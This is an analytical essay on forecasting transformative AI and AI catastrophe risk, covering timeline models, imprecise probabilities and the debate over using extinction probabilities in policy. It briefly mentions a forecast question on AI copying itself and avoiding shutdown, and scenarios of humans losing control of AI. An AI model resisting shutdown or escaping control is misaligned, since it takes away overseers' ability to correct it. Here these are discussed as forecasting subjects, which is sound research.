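The AI Futures Project first built its model on METR's time horizons, which it called the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The model forecasts when a company will have an "automated coder", meaning an AI so good that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It estimates how much effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better algorithms, that milestone requires, and simulates how AI speeds up the research that increases effective compute. The model therefore includes this feedback, but whether such feedback makes past trends useless is part of the dispute over non-ergodic processes.

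The target horizon was a weak point from the start. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo had cut his target from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he was using, that one judgement moves the forecast date about six months earlier. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

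They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder:

5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21 months

That gives May 2028. The target matters much less here, because using the median-case value of 32 from the project's full model would add only three and a half months.

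The present uplift matters far more. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, which is probably too high. The formula gives September 2027 if the present uplift is 4 and May 2029 if it is 1.2. The doubling time is also partly a judgement. Anthropic's surveys imply about two months, or three and a half after correcting for one unusually strong model, and Kokotajlo chose five partly out of deference to other researchers.

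The new method is an advance, although the answer still depends on judgement. A company can narrow the range of 1.2 to 4 by timing its engineers with and without AI this year, whereas nobody can time enough people on three-year tasks to learn which horizon is sufficient. The project also built a version of the model based on AI companies' revenue, and all three versions gave similar dates for the automated coder. This is mildly reassuring, but the same three people chose the settings for each.

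Those three people also reached different forecasts from a shared model. Assuming AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Their 90th percentiles were much further apart, at April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively. They agreed closely on the earliest plausible date, since all three gave a 10 percent chance by June 2027 or sooner.

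### When the model was surprised

In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three.

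They responded by keeping only the simulated histories that matched the new figure. This gave a median date of February 2027 for a "superhuman AI researcher". A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. All the forecasters now think the milestone will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

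The new date depends heavily on one estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it were 1.3 times, AI's contribution couldn't be as high as 1.7, and the result would be much less surprising. Lifland and colleagues looked for the reason their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

### Which judgements matter

Each of these forecasts depends on someone's judgement at the most important step. A post-Keynesian could argue that the charts and simulations only disguise an opinion, and point out that Kokotajlo changed his target because a new system impressed him.

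Modellers reply that a model shows which opinions matter. If one person forecasts 2030 and another 2050, a model can help them find out whether they disagree about the doubling time, which METR can measure, or about the target, which it can't. Sarma and colleagues make this case for Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which AI speeds up AI research. They think its main contribution was to show that whether people expect a gradual or a sudden transition depends largely on how fast they think AI will automate research. Models can also help funders decide what to study. After Cotra's model, the most valuable thing to measure was algorithmic progress, and now it is probably how much AI speeds up research inside the laboratories.

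This reply works better for some judgements than for others. A model can rank only the assumptions it includes, and the miss in November suggests that something was left out or badly misjudged. Outsiders might have spotted the problem, but Sarma and colleagues say that nobody has systematically replicated or stress-tested Cotra's model or Davidson's.

The models also support some claims better than others. Three people who disagree by decades about the slowest plausible path still agree that an automated coder could arrive within a year. A government can act on that without settling on a median, as long as it accepts that the chance of an early arrival isn't negligible. The evidence for that chance comes mostly from measurements.

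## The case for ranges and degrees of ignorance in place of one probability

AI forecasters already publish ranges, such as the AI Futures Project's 35 to 65 percent chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Some philosophers, statisticians and risk analysts think forecasts should often be ranges. They agree with Bayesians that people can quantify their uncertainty about a one-off event, but think a single number usually implies more knowledge than anyone has.

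### Ellsberg's urn

Their most famous example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961). An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. If a correct bet on the color of the next ball wins $100, most people would rather bet on red than on black. They would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each time they choose the bet whose odds they know, which are 30 in 90 for red and 60 in 90 for "black or yellow".

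No single set of credences fits both choices. If *r*, *b* and *y* are the probabilities of the three colours, preferring red to black means *r* > *b*. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" means *b* + *y* > *r* + *y*, so *b* > *r*. Savage's axioms rule out this pattern, but Savage made the same choices when he faced the bets.

Ellsberg considered such choices deliberate and orderly. He thought many people act as if the worst outcome were somewhat more likely than in their best estimate, even though they don't expect it.

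The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a rival explanation of the urn choices: people suspect that whoever offers the bet can manipulate the odds. Kay's old man had the same suspicion about strangers with a pack of cards, and a Bayesian with ordinary credences can share it. Some experiments have also found that the pattern is rarer than people assume. The urn choices are therefore good evidence that single credences describe many people badly, but not that those people choose well.

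### A set of credences

Imprecise probability replaces a person's single credence with a set of credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee. Each member has one credence and updates it in the usual Bayesian way, and the members together represent one person's opinion.

For Ellsberg's urn, every member gives red exactly 1/3. Their credences in black run from 0 to 2/3, and each gives yellow the remainder. They all give "black or yellow" 2/3, but their credences in "red or yellow" go as low as 1/3. Someone who judges each bet by its least favourable member will therefore make the common choices, preferring red to black and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow".

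Prices can express the same idea. Gina will pay up to $20 for a ticket worth $100 if transformative AI arrives by 2040, and up to $50 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. Paying $50 for the second ticket amounts to selling the first for $50, so her buying price for the first is $20, her selling price is $50, and her probability range is 20 to 50 percent. In committee terms, she accepts a bet only if no member expects to lose by it. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) compares this test to a regulator checking whether a financial position is acceptable under every stress scenario in a set.

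Gina's buying prices add up to $70, as Dana's prices did at credences of 40 and 30 percent, but a bookmaker can't exploit Gina. Dana would sell both tickets for $70, although together they are certain to pay $100. Gina wants at least $50 for the ticket on transformative AI and $80 for the other, so a bookmaker would have to pay her $130 for the same $100.

A range can also come from precise judgements. Suppose Gina puts the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60 percent and the chance that researchers will still have no reliable way to control it at 50 percent, but has no idea how the two relate. The chance of both is at most 50 percent, the smaller of the two figures, and at least 10 percent, because 60 and 50 add up to 10 more than 100. Multiplying the figures to get 30 percent assumes that the two events are independent, and she has no evidence for that.

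Sometimes no single probability seems right. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It is hard to say how confident anyone should be that the next object will be toothpaste. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues for leaving such beliefs indeterminate. A person with a single credence can't express that indeterminacy in her betting, because she must consider at least one side of a bet acceptable at any odds.

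### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn (2026) wants AI experts to report their ignorance separately. He cites a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. He suspects that some of this 250-fold gap comes from people answering different questions.

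His example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. Three reasonable questions have different answers:

- How much does the evidence support a star? One side in six certainly has one, so the answer is 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- How much does the evidence leave possible? Two sides are certainly blank, so the answer is 4/6. This is Plausibility.
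- How likely is a star? One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so 1/3 is a natural estimate.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance. If you saw all six sides, both would equal the ordinary probability.

These ideas belong to Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. It is most useful when the evidence concerns the reliability of a source. In Lohn's example, which uses characters from the board game Cluedo, Mrs Peacock is 80 percent reliable and accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Her accusation gives 80 percent Belief in his guilt but no Belief in his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right by chance.

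Miss Scarlett, who is 75 percent reliable, then accuses Professor Plum. If there was only one murderer, the witnesses can't both be reliable, which rules out 60 percent of the possibilities (0.8 × 0.75). In the remaining 40 percent, only Mrs Peacock is reliable (0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent), only Miss Scarlett is (15 percent), or neither is (5 percent). Dividing Mrs Peacock's 20 percent by the remaining 40 percent gives a Belief of 50 percent in Mustard's guilt. Including the cases where neither witness is reliable gives a Plausibility of 62.5 percent. Policymakers who hear one eminent researcher predict catastrophe and another dismiss it are in a similar position to the jury.

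Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet [*C*, *N*, *I*]: certainty of catastrophe, certainty of no catastrophe, and ignorance, which add up to 1. Belief is *C* and Plausibility is *C* + *I*. He converts a triplet into a probability by ignoring *I*:

*p* = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

Suppose Hugo's triplet is [0.25, 0.75, 0] and Iris's is [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. Both give a probability of 0.25, since 0.001 is a quarter of 0.001 + 0.003. Hugo thinks he knows the odds, and his Plausibility is also 0.25. Iris has almost no evidence either way, and her Plausibility is 0.997. A policymaker has little reason to commission more research after consulting Hugo, but strong reason to do so after consulting Iris. A little evidence that raised Iris's *C* from 0.001 to 0.002 would raise her probability from 0.25 to 0.40, but the same evidence would hardly affect Hugo's.

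The match between their probabilities depends on Lohn's formula, however. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes the "pignistic" probability, which splits the ignorance equally between the two outcomes. Under this rule, Hugo's probability is still 25 percent, but Iris's is 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50 percent. Lohn's formula in effect assumes that the sides Iris hasn't seen resemble the 0.4 percent she has, which is a bold assumption.

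Lohn also shows that the sceptical and concerned groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe. Triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] give probabilities of 0.1 and 25 percent respectively. The groups would then disagree about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know. But he doubts this explanation, because the concerned group was persuaded by some arguments for catastrophe that did not persuade the sceptics.

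### Combining two experts

Suppose one expert says 15 percent and another says 20. In Lohn's appendix, the result depends heavily on what the experts mean by the remaining 85 and 80 percent. If they mean that they are certain of no catastrophe to that degree, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the analyst multiplies them:

1. The experts agree on catastrophe with weight 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.
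2. They agree on no catastrophe with weight 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68.
3. They conflict with weight 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29.

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the rest by 0.71, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives the triplet [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

If the experts instead mean that they are ignorant about the rest, their judgments don't conflict, and their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.32. Lohn also tries treating each expert as only 30 percent reliable, which moves 70 percent of the weight to ignorance. For experts who have read the same evidence, he uses logarithmic pooling, a kind of averaging.

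| Meaning of the remaining 85 and 80 percent | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| The same, but experts are 30 percent reliable | Dempster | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| The same, but experts are 30 percent reliable | Yager | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| The same, but experts also share their evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 0.05 | 0.75 |

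The figure of 4 percent, which is lower than either expert's own estimate, is suspect because it treats 15 and 20 percent as independent evidence against catastrophe, as if both experts had started at 50 percent and become less worried. If both had instead started at 1 percent and become more worried because of separate evidence, Bayes' theorem would give a combined probability of 81 percent. An analyst therefore can't infer an expert's evidence from a stated probability without knowing the expert's starting probability.

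Lohn calls the variety of rules and their sometimes strange results "an important shortcoming". He also concedes that experts may be less accurate about Belief and Plausibility than about probabilities, with which they have more practice. His practical recommendation, which doesn't depend on any of the rules, is that policymakers keep asking for a probability but also ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against.

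### When a range settles nothing

The minister's retraining programme is worth funding only if the chance of transformative AI is above 10 percent. A range of 15 to 40 percent settles the matter as well as a single number would, but a range of 5 to 40 percent does not. Critics say that honest ranges for AI will usually straddle the threshold, as the second one does. Defenders reply that if the evidence doesn't settle the question, forecasters shouldn't pretend that it does. That is a fair defence of the forecaster, but the minister still needs some further rule for choosing.

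Elga argues that ranges can lead people to make choices that are plainly bad. Suppose Jon's range for AGI by 2040 is 30 to 70 percent, and somebody offers him two bets in turn:

- Bet A wins $15 if AGI doesn't arrive by 2040 and loses $10 if it does.
- Bet B wins $15 if AGI arrives by 2040 and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Each bet is worth between −$2.50 and $7.50 to him, so he may refuse both. But taking both would earn him $5 whatever happened, and anyone with a single credence would take at least one. Elga concluded that perfectly rational people have perfectly sharp probabilities. Other philosophers pointed out that some rules for choosing with ranges forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rule his critics proposed has odd consequences in other problems.

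The widest range, 0 to 100 percent, has a worse defect as an expression of complete ignorance about AGI, because no evidence can ever change it. After every member of the committee updates, the committee still contains members at every value. Gong and Meng (2021), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, found that without prior information, two of the updating rules they compared cannot learn from data, however informative the data are. A range of 1 to 99 percent does respond to evidence. Evidence a thousand times as likely if AGI is near as if it is not would raise the lower end to 91 percent. A critic who thinks nobody knows anything about AGI's date should therefore not use a range of 0 to 100 percent, unless she also thinks no evidence could ever bear on it.

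### Evidence that widens a range

A range of probabilities can widen when new evidence arrives, whatever that evidence turns out to be, even though people expect learning to make them less uncertain. Philosophers and statisticians call this dilation. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, you have no idea whether a claim is true. Someone who knows the answer writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side of a fair coin and the other on the tails side. He paints over the coin's markings so that you can't tell which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up.

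Your credence in heads was exactly 50 percent before the toss. Now it should equal your credence in the claim, because the coin shows heads if and only if the claim is true. Since you know nothing about the claim, your range for heads becomes 0 to 100 percent. The same would have happened if the claim's denial had landed facing up.

Something similar could happen to an AI regulator who thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a new model can help people build a biological weapon. An anonymous source tells her that it can, but she has no idea whether the source is honest or always says the opposite of the truth. If her range for the chance that the source is honest is 0 to 100 percent, her range for the chance that the model can help also becomes 0 to 100 percent, whichever answer the source gives. She might therefore prefer not to hear from the source. A Bayesian who thinks the source is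 equally likely to be honest or to reverse the truth would stay at 50 percent.

The statistician Andrew Gelman made the same complaint using the example of a coin toss and a fight between a boxer and a wrestler. In Gelman's *The boxer, the wrestler, and the coin flip, again* (2011), a reader quotes him as saying that this kind of reasoning "degrades our inference about the coin flip".

Defenders reply that each member of the committee updates sensibly. A member who trusts the source should become more worried, and one who thinks the source is lying should become less worried. The regulator has received information but doesn't know whether it should make her more or less worried. This is a reasonable defence of her new range, though it undermines the principle that free information is never harmful. Dilation also makes the width of a range an unreliable measure of how much evidence someone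 has, which Keynes called weight. The regulator had a narrow range before the call only because she thought both answers equally likely.

In practice, a regulator usually has some idea how reliable her sources are. If she thinks this caller is right between 60 and 90 percent of the time, her probability of danger after the call ranges from 60 to 90 percent, and she has learned that the model is probably dangerous.

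### Who chooses the endpoints

The objection that 30 percent is falsely precise also applies to "20 to 50 percent", because Gina has no better reason to stop at 20 than at 19. Near a threshold, this matters as much as it does for a single number. The minister should fund the programme if the range starts at 11 percent but may hesitate if it starts at 9. Paul Davidson's objection also applies to both ends of the range, because past data justify neither if the rules of a process change.

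Gina could try to refine her range by weighting each value in it. But if she gave half her weight to 20 percent and half to 50, her average would be 35 percent, and she would be back to a single credence. Defenders of ranges deny that she has such weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a practical answer, that a model should be only as detailed as its purpose requires. For example, someone calculating a cannonball's path can ignore the moon, which matters for predicting tides.

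Ranges are also harder to check than single probabilities. The Brier score rewards a forecaster for stating her real credence, but mathematicians have proved that no scoring rule that gives a single number can do this for imprecise probabilities in general. A forecaster who always answers "0 to 100 percent" will never be wrong, and one who answers "20 to 50" can't easily find out whether her range should have been narrower. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) tries to adapt scoring rules to sets of probabilities, but AI forecasters don't yet have as substantial a record of scored ranges as they do of scored credences.

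### How readily a credence would move

Bayesians can express ignorance by reporting how much new evidence would change a credence. By Laplace's rule, the chance of heads is 50 percent both for a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and for a coin that nobody has tossed. If the next toss lands heads, the chance rises to 50.5 percent for the first coin and 67 percent for the second. Philosophers call a credence's stability under new evidence its resilience, and Tom Davidson measures it for AGI with virtual successes.

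A forecaster can report the resilience of her probability in a sentence, for example "30 percent, but a month of study could easily take me to 15 or 50". Hugo and Iris can also express their difference this way, since they both say 25 percent but only Iris expects to change her mind. Their single probabilities remain easy to score, unlike ranges. But estimating resilience requires a forecaster to imagine the evidence she might see, which is hard if the most important evidence about AI will be of a kind nobody has thought of.

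Resilience doesn't explain why people prefer to bet on red in Ellsberg's urn. A Bayesian who gives black the same 1/3 chance as red will pay the same for either bet, however little she knows about the black balls. People who prefer red think their ignorance is a reason to pay less for the bet on black, whereas for her it is only a reason to look inside the urn if she can.

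## The case against using catastrophe probabilities in public policy

A forecaster who puts a probability at 25 percent, and adds that a month of study might halve it, may know enough to plan her own career. But a government that restricts other people's activities because of her estimate has to explain the estimate to them. The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that no government can do this for the probability that AI will cause human extinction.

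Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept forecasts of AI catastrophe as research and as a guide to private decisions. They also largely agree with Bayesians, against Paul Davidson, that unique events can have probabilities. They object to the forecasts' use in policy on grounds of legitimacy. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to justify them, because people can ignore them. But in a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from publishing the weights of their models, much of the burden falls on the people who would have used those models. They are entitled to an explanation of the probability used to justify the ban, which only the forecaster can give.

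Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by generalising from past cases, by deducing the probability from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

### Past cases, theories and asteroids

A car insurer estimates risk from past accidents. It has to choose which drivers to count, and a different choice might change its estimate by 20 percent, a difference it can tolerate. Political forecasters have a harder choice. When Greece seemed likely to leave the euro in 2015, no country had ever left. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that forecasters could still treat the case as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.

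Narayanan and Kapoor think that some events fit their reference classes better than others, and that extinction by AI fits far worse than any event Tetlock has studied. Others have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and mass-casualty accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps anyone estimate whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

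A good theory can make up for missing cases. No asteroid has ever wiped out humanity, but scientists can estimate the chance that one will:

1. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they know how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy rises.
2. They extend that relationship to impacts larger than any they have observed.
3. Using data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics, they calculate how large an impact would darken the sky for long enough to destroy agriculture worldwide.
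4. They read off how often impacts of that size should occur.

For AI, the closest thing to step 3 is the assumption, in models like Cotra's, that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far weaker than the physics of dust clouds. Even if the assumption were correct, it would help estimate when human-level AI might arrive but would not show whether people would lose control of it.

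Malcolm Sharpe, commenting on the essay at AI Snake Oil, noticed another difference between asteroid risk and AI risk. Astronomers can calculate the risk of an impact as if nobody would try to deflect the asteroid, and a government can then decide whether deflection is worth paying for. AI has no such baseline, because it doesn't exist without human activity, and companies already work on making their systems controllable in order to sell them. When a forecaster says 5 percent, a minister can't tell how much precaution the forecaster has assumed. Sharpe's conclusion that probabilities are useless here goes too far, since a forecaster can give one figure with a particular law in place and another without it. However, few of the headline numbers come in that form.

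### What the 2022 tournament found

That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. The most thorough test of it is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 people, some of them experts on particular dangers and others "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

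| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The middle half of the AI experts' estimates span a factor of nearly 50. Forecasters also disagreed about nearer dates. According to a comment on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by the end of 2030 was one in a million, but the highest answer was 10 percent.

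Narayanan and Kapoor also read the reasons the forecasters gave. Forecasters suggested that AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the Earth to make computers run faster, or that it might look for resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes the forecasters' hunches more credible than anybody else's.

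The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, although they had four months to persuade one another and could earn money for doing so. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found this hard to explain if the participants were careful Bayesians, and easier to explain if people looked for evidence that confirmed their views once there was little danger of being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

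One possible explanation is that four months of online comments on a dozen subjects left too little time for AI. To test this, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI for eight weeks of reading, discussion and video calls in April and May 2023, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, but half of those who lowered their estimates cited a development outside the debate, the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

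The two groups then looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and bring them closer together. Among the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the groups from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The concerned and sceptical groups largely agreed that powerful AI is coming. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 percent of economically relevant cognitive work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group began from the fact that more intelligent species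 have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the numbers mostly reflect beliefs people held before they looked at the details, but weaker evidence that the numbers are useless for policy. One participant thought governments should respond the same way to a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying as to a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high.

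### The forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policymakers shouldn't trust catastrophe forecasts just because the forecasters have the best records. They point out that a good record at calling elections wouldn't make anyone believe the same person's prediction that aliens will land within a year. They add that it is very hard to tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates tiny probabilities.

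They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same but never reports less than 1 percent, so G overstates a one-in-a-million chance ten-thousandfold.

They compare F and G using the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If ε is G's minimum of 0.01, the calculation goes like this:

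1. Only one question in a hundred, a fraction ε, has a true probability below the minimum. F and G behave identically on all the others.
2. On those few questions F's expected lead is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, the lead is only about ε² or ε³.
3. Luck affects every score. Its variance is about 0.1 per question, so the average over *N* questions has a standard error of √(0.1/*N*).
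4. For the standard error to be well below F's lead, *N* has to be about 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score, which is a hundred million forecasts. Under the Brier score it has to be about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that nobody can detect this kind of exaggeration from a track record. The number of questions required is so large partly because F and G answer different ones. If they answered the same questions, their luck would cancel out wherever they agreed, and 100,000 to 200,000 questions would separate them under either score. Testers would need fewer than 2,000 if they could pick out events with true chances below 1 percent. Over 1,600 such questions, G's forecasts imply that 16 events will happen, but only about 8 will.

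It is hard to find questions that would test how well forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction by AI. The questions would have to concern rare, independent events that resolve soon and resemble extinction by AI closely enough for a forecaster's skill to carry over. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, explain that the tournaments that made superforecasters famous used events that question-writers had judged 10 to 90 percent likely. They expect the benefit of their methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and admit that nobody knows at what probability it disappears.

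### Why the estimates might be too high

If exaggeration can't be detected from track records, it matters whether forecasters have reasons to exaggerate. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. According to the tournament report, as quoted in a comment on the institute's announcement, about 42 percent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9 percent of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement.

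How a question is asked can matter even more. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave extinction risks about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought that experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, but nobody had tested this.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the logarithmic score biases forecasts upward, because it gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. A forecaster who is unsure of the odds has an incentive to report a number near the top of her range. Suppose she thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in a million, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100. She maximizes her expected score by reporting the average, 0.34 percent, which is 34 times the middle value. A Bayesian would not call this a bias,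 because someone who picks one of three urns at random, with red balls in those proportions, has a 0.34 percent chance of drawing red.

They don't examine why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that the burden of proof falls on the high estimates, which people are using to argue for restricting freedom.

### Rival base rates

Some of Tetlock's colleagues would dispute how special AI is. In a chapter of *The Future of Risk Management*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the view that every event is unique in some way and that its uniqueness depends on how people define the reference class. For AI, different reference classes produce very different estimates.

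Scott Alexander, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, gives two conflicting base rates for AI catastrophe in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a reply to Tyler Cowen on Astral Codex Ten. Humans have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everyone, which gives a base rate of about 0 percent. But a humanlike species has produced a more intelligent successor about a dozen times, and by his account the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which gives a base rate of about 100 percent. Alexander notes that LessWrong users call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

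Scott Alexander agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that base rates can't settle the question, but he thinks people should then make their best guess from other arguments. His own guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe was 33 percent. He argues that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, the lack of a base rate for starships wouldn't lead anyone to call it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if they announced an 80 percent chance of an alien landing within ten years, people would rightly ask for evidence. The examples are compatible, because Alexander's astronomers can see the ship. The two sides disagree about whether today's AI systems are comparable evidence of danger, and no reference class can settle that.

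The economist Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, tried playing the game thoroughly. He collected many reference classes for extinction by AGI within about 50 years, and three of them show how much the choice matters:

- Other species, after a much more capable one appears: a weighted average of 6.7 percent go extinct.
- Other threats to humanity, such as asteroids, supernovas and biological weapons: 0.005 percent.
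- Earlier inventions that seemed threatening: 3.9 percent.

The figure for inventions comes mostly from the prior, since none of them has caused extinction. Freitas-Groff in effect adds two imaginary half-cases to the record, one with extinction and one without, so 81 inventions that caused no extinction would give 0.5/82, or 0.6 percent. Laplace's rule would give 1/83, about twice as much.

His priors range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combines the classes. He accepts the tennis objection only in part, arguing that some classes are more plausible than others and that people can at least see which ones they must rely on to reach a high number. That helps someone examining her own beliefs, but it does little for a government that has to convince a sceptic, because the sceptic can choose a different class.

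### Doing nothing also needs an estimate

A government that declines to act also takes a chance with other people's lives. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Price (2024) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests the record of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of extinction by AI is 38,000 times as high as that limit.

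Price puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the danger, while Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want restrictions. Price explains how such disputes arise. Criminal courts demand strong proof of guilt because convicting an innocent person is so bad, and emergency rooms admit many healthy people because sending home a heart attack patient is worse. To decide which of these AI policy resembles, we have to judge how bad each mistake would be and, at least roughly, how likely. Price adds that rough and disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is an option. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real risk was about 1 in 100.

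Price's principle is dangerous because anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome, however unlikely, could use it to stop anything. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI catastrophe are far from tiny. But Narayanan and Kapoor reject those probabilities, so his answer won't persuade them.

Tetlock and colleagues make a better argument for keeping probabilities in a reply to Nassim Taleb. Officials can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, and without estimating how likely each one is, they can't separate serious warnings from far-fetched ones. Whoever tells the most frightening story can then block new technology. Tetlock and colleagues would have forecasters estimate the odds and elected officials decide how many false alarms to tolerate. This partly solves the legitimacy problem, since voters can hold officials responsible for that decision, but the forecasters'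 odds remain as hard to justify as before.

The estimated probability of catastrophe matters because so many lives are involved. In a simple cost-benefit calculation, a 1 percent chance of eight billion deaths is equivalent to 80 million deaths, and a 0.01 percent chance to 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that governments will adopt drastic measures, such as halting AI development, because of an estimate that nobody can distinguish from one a hundred times smaller.

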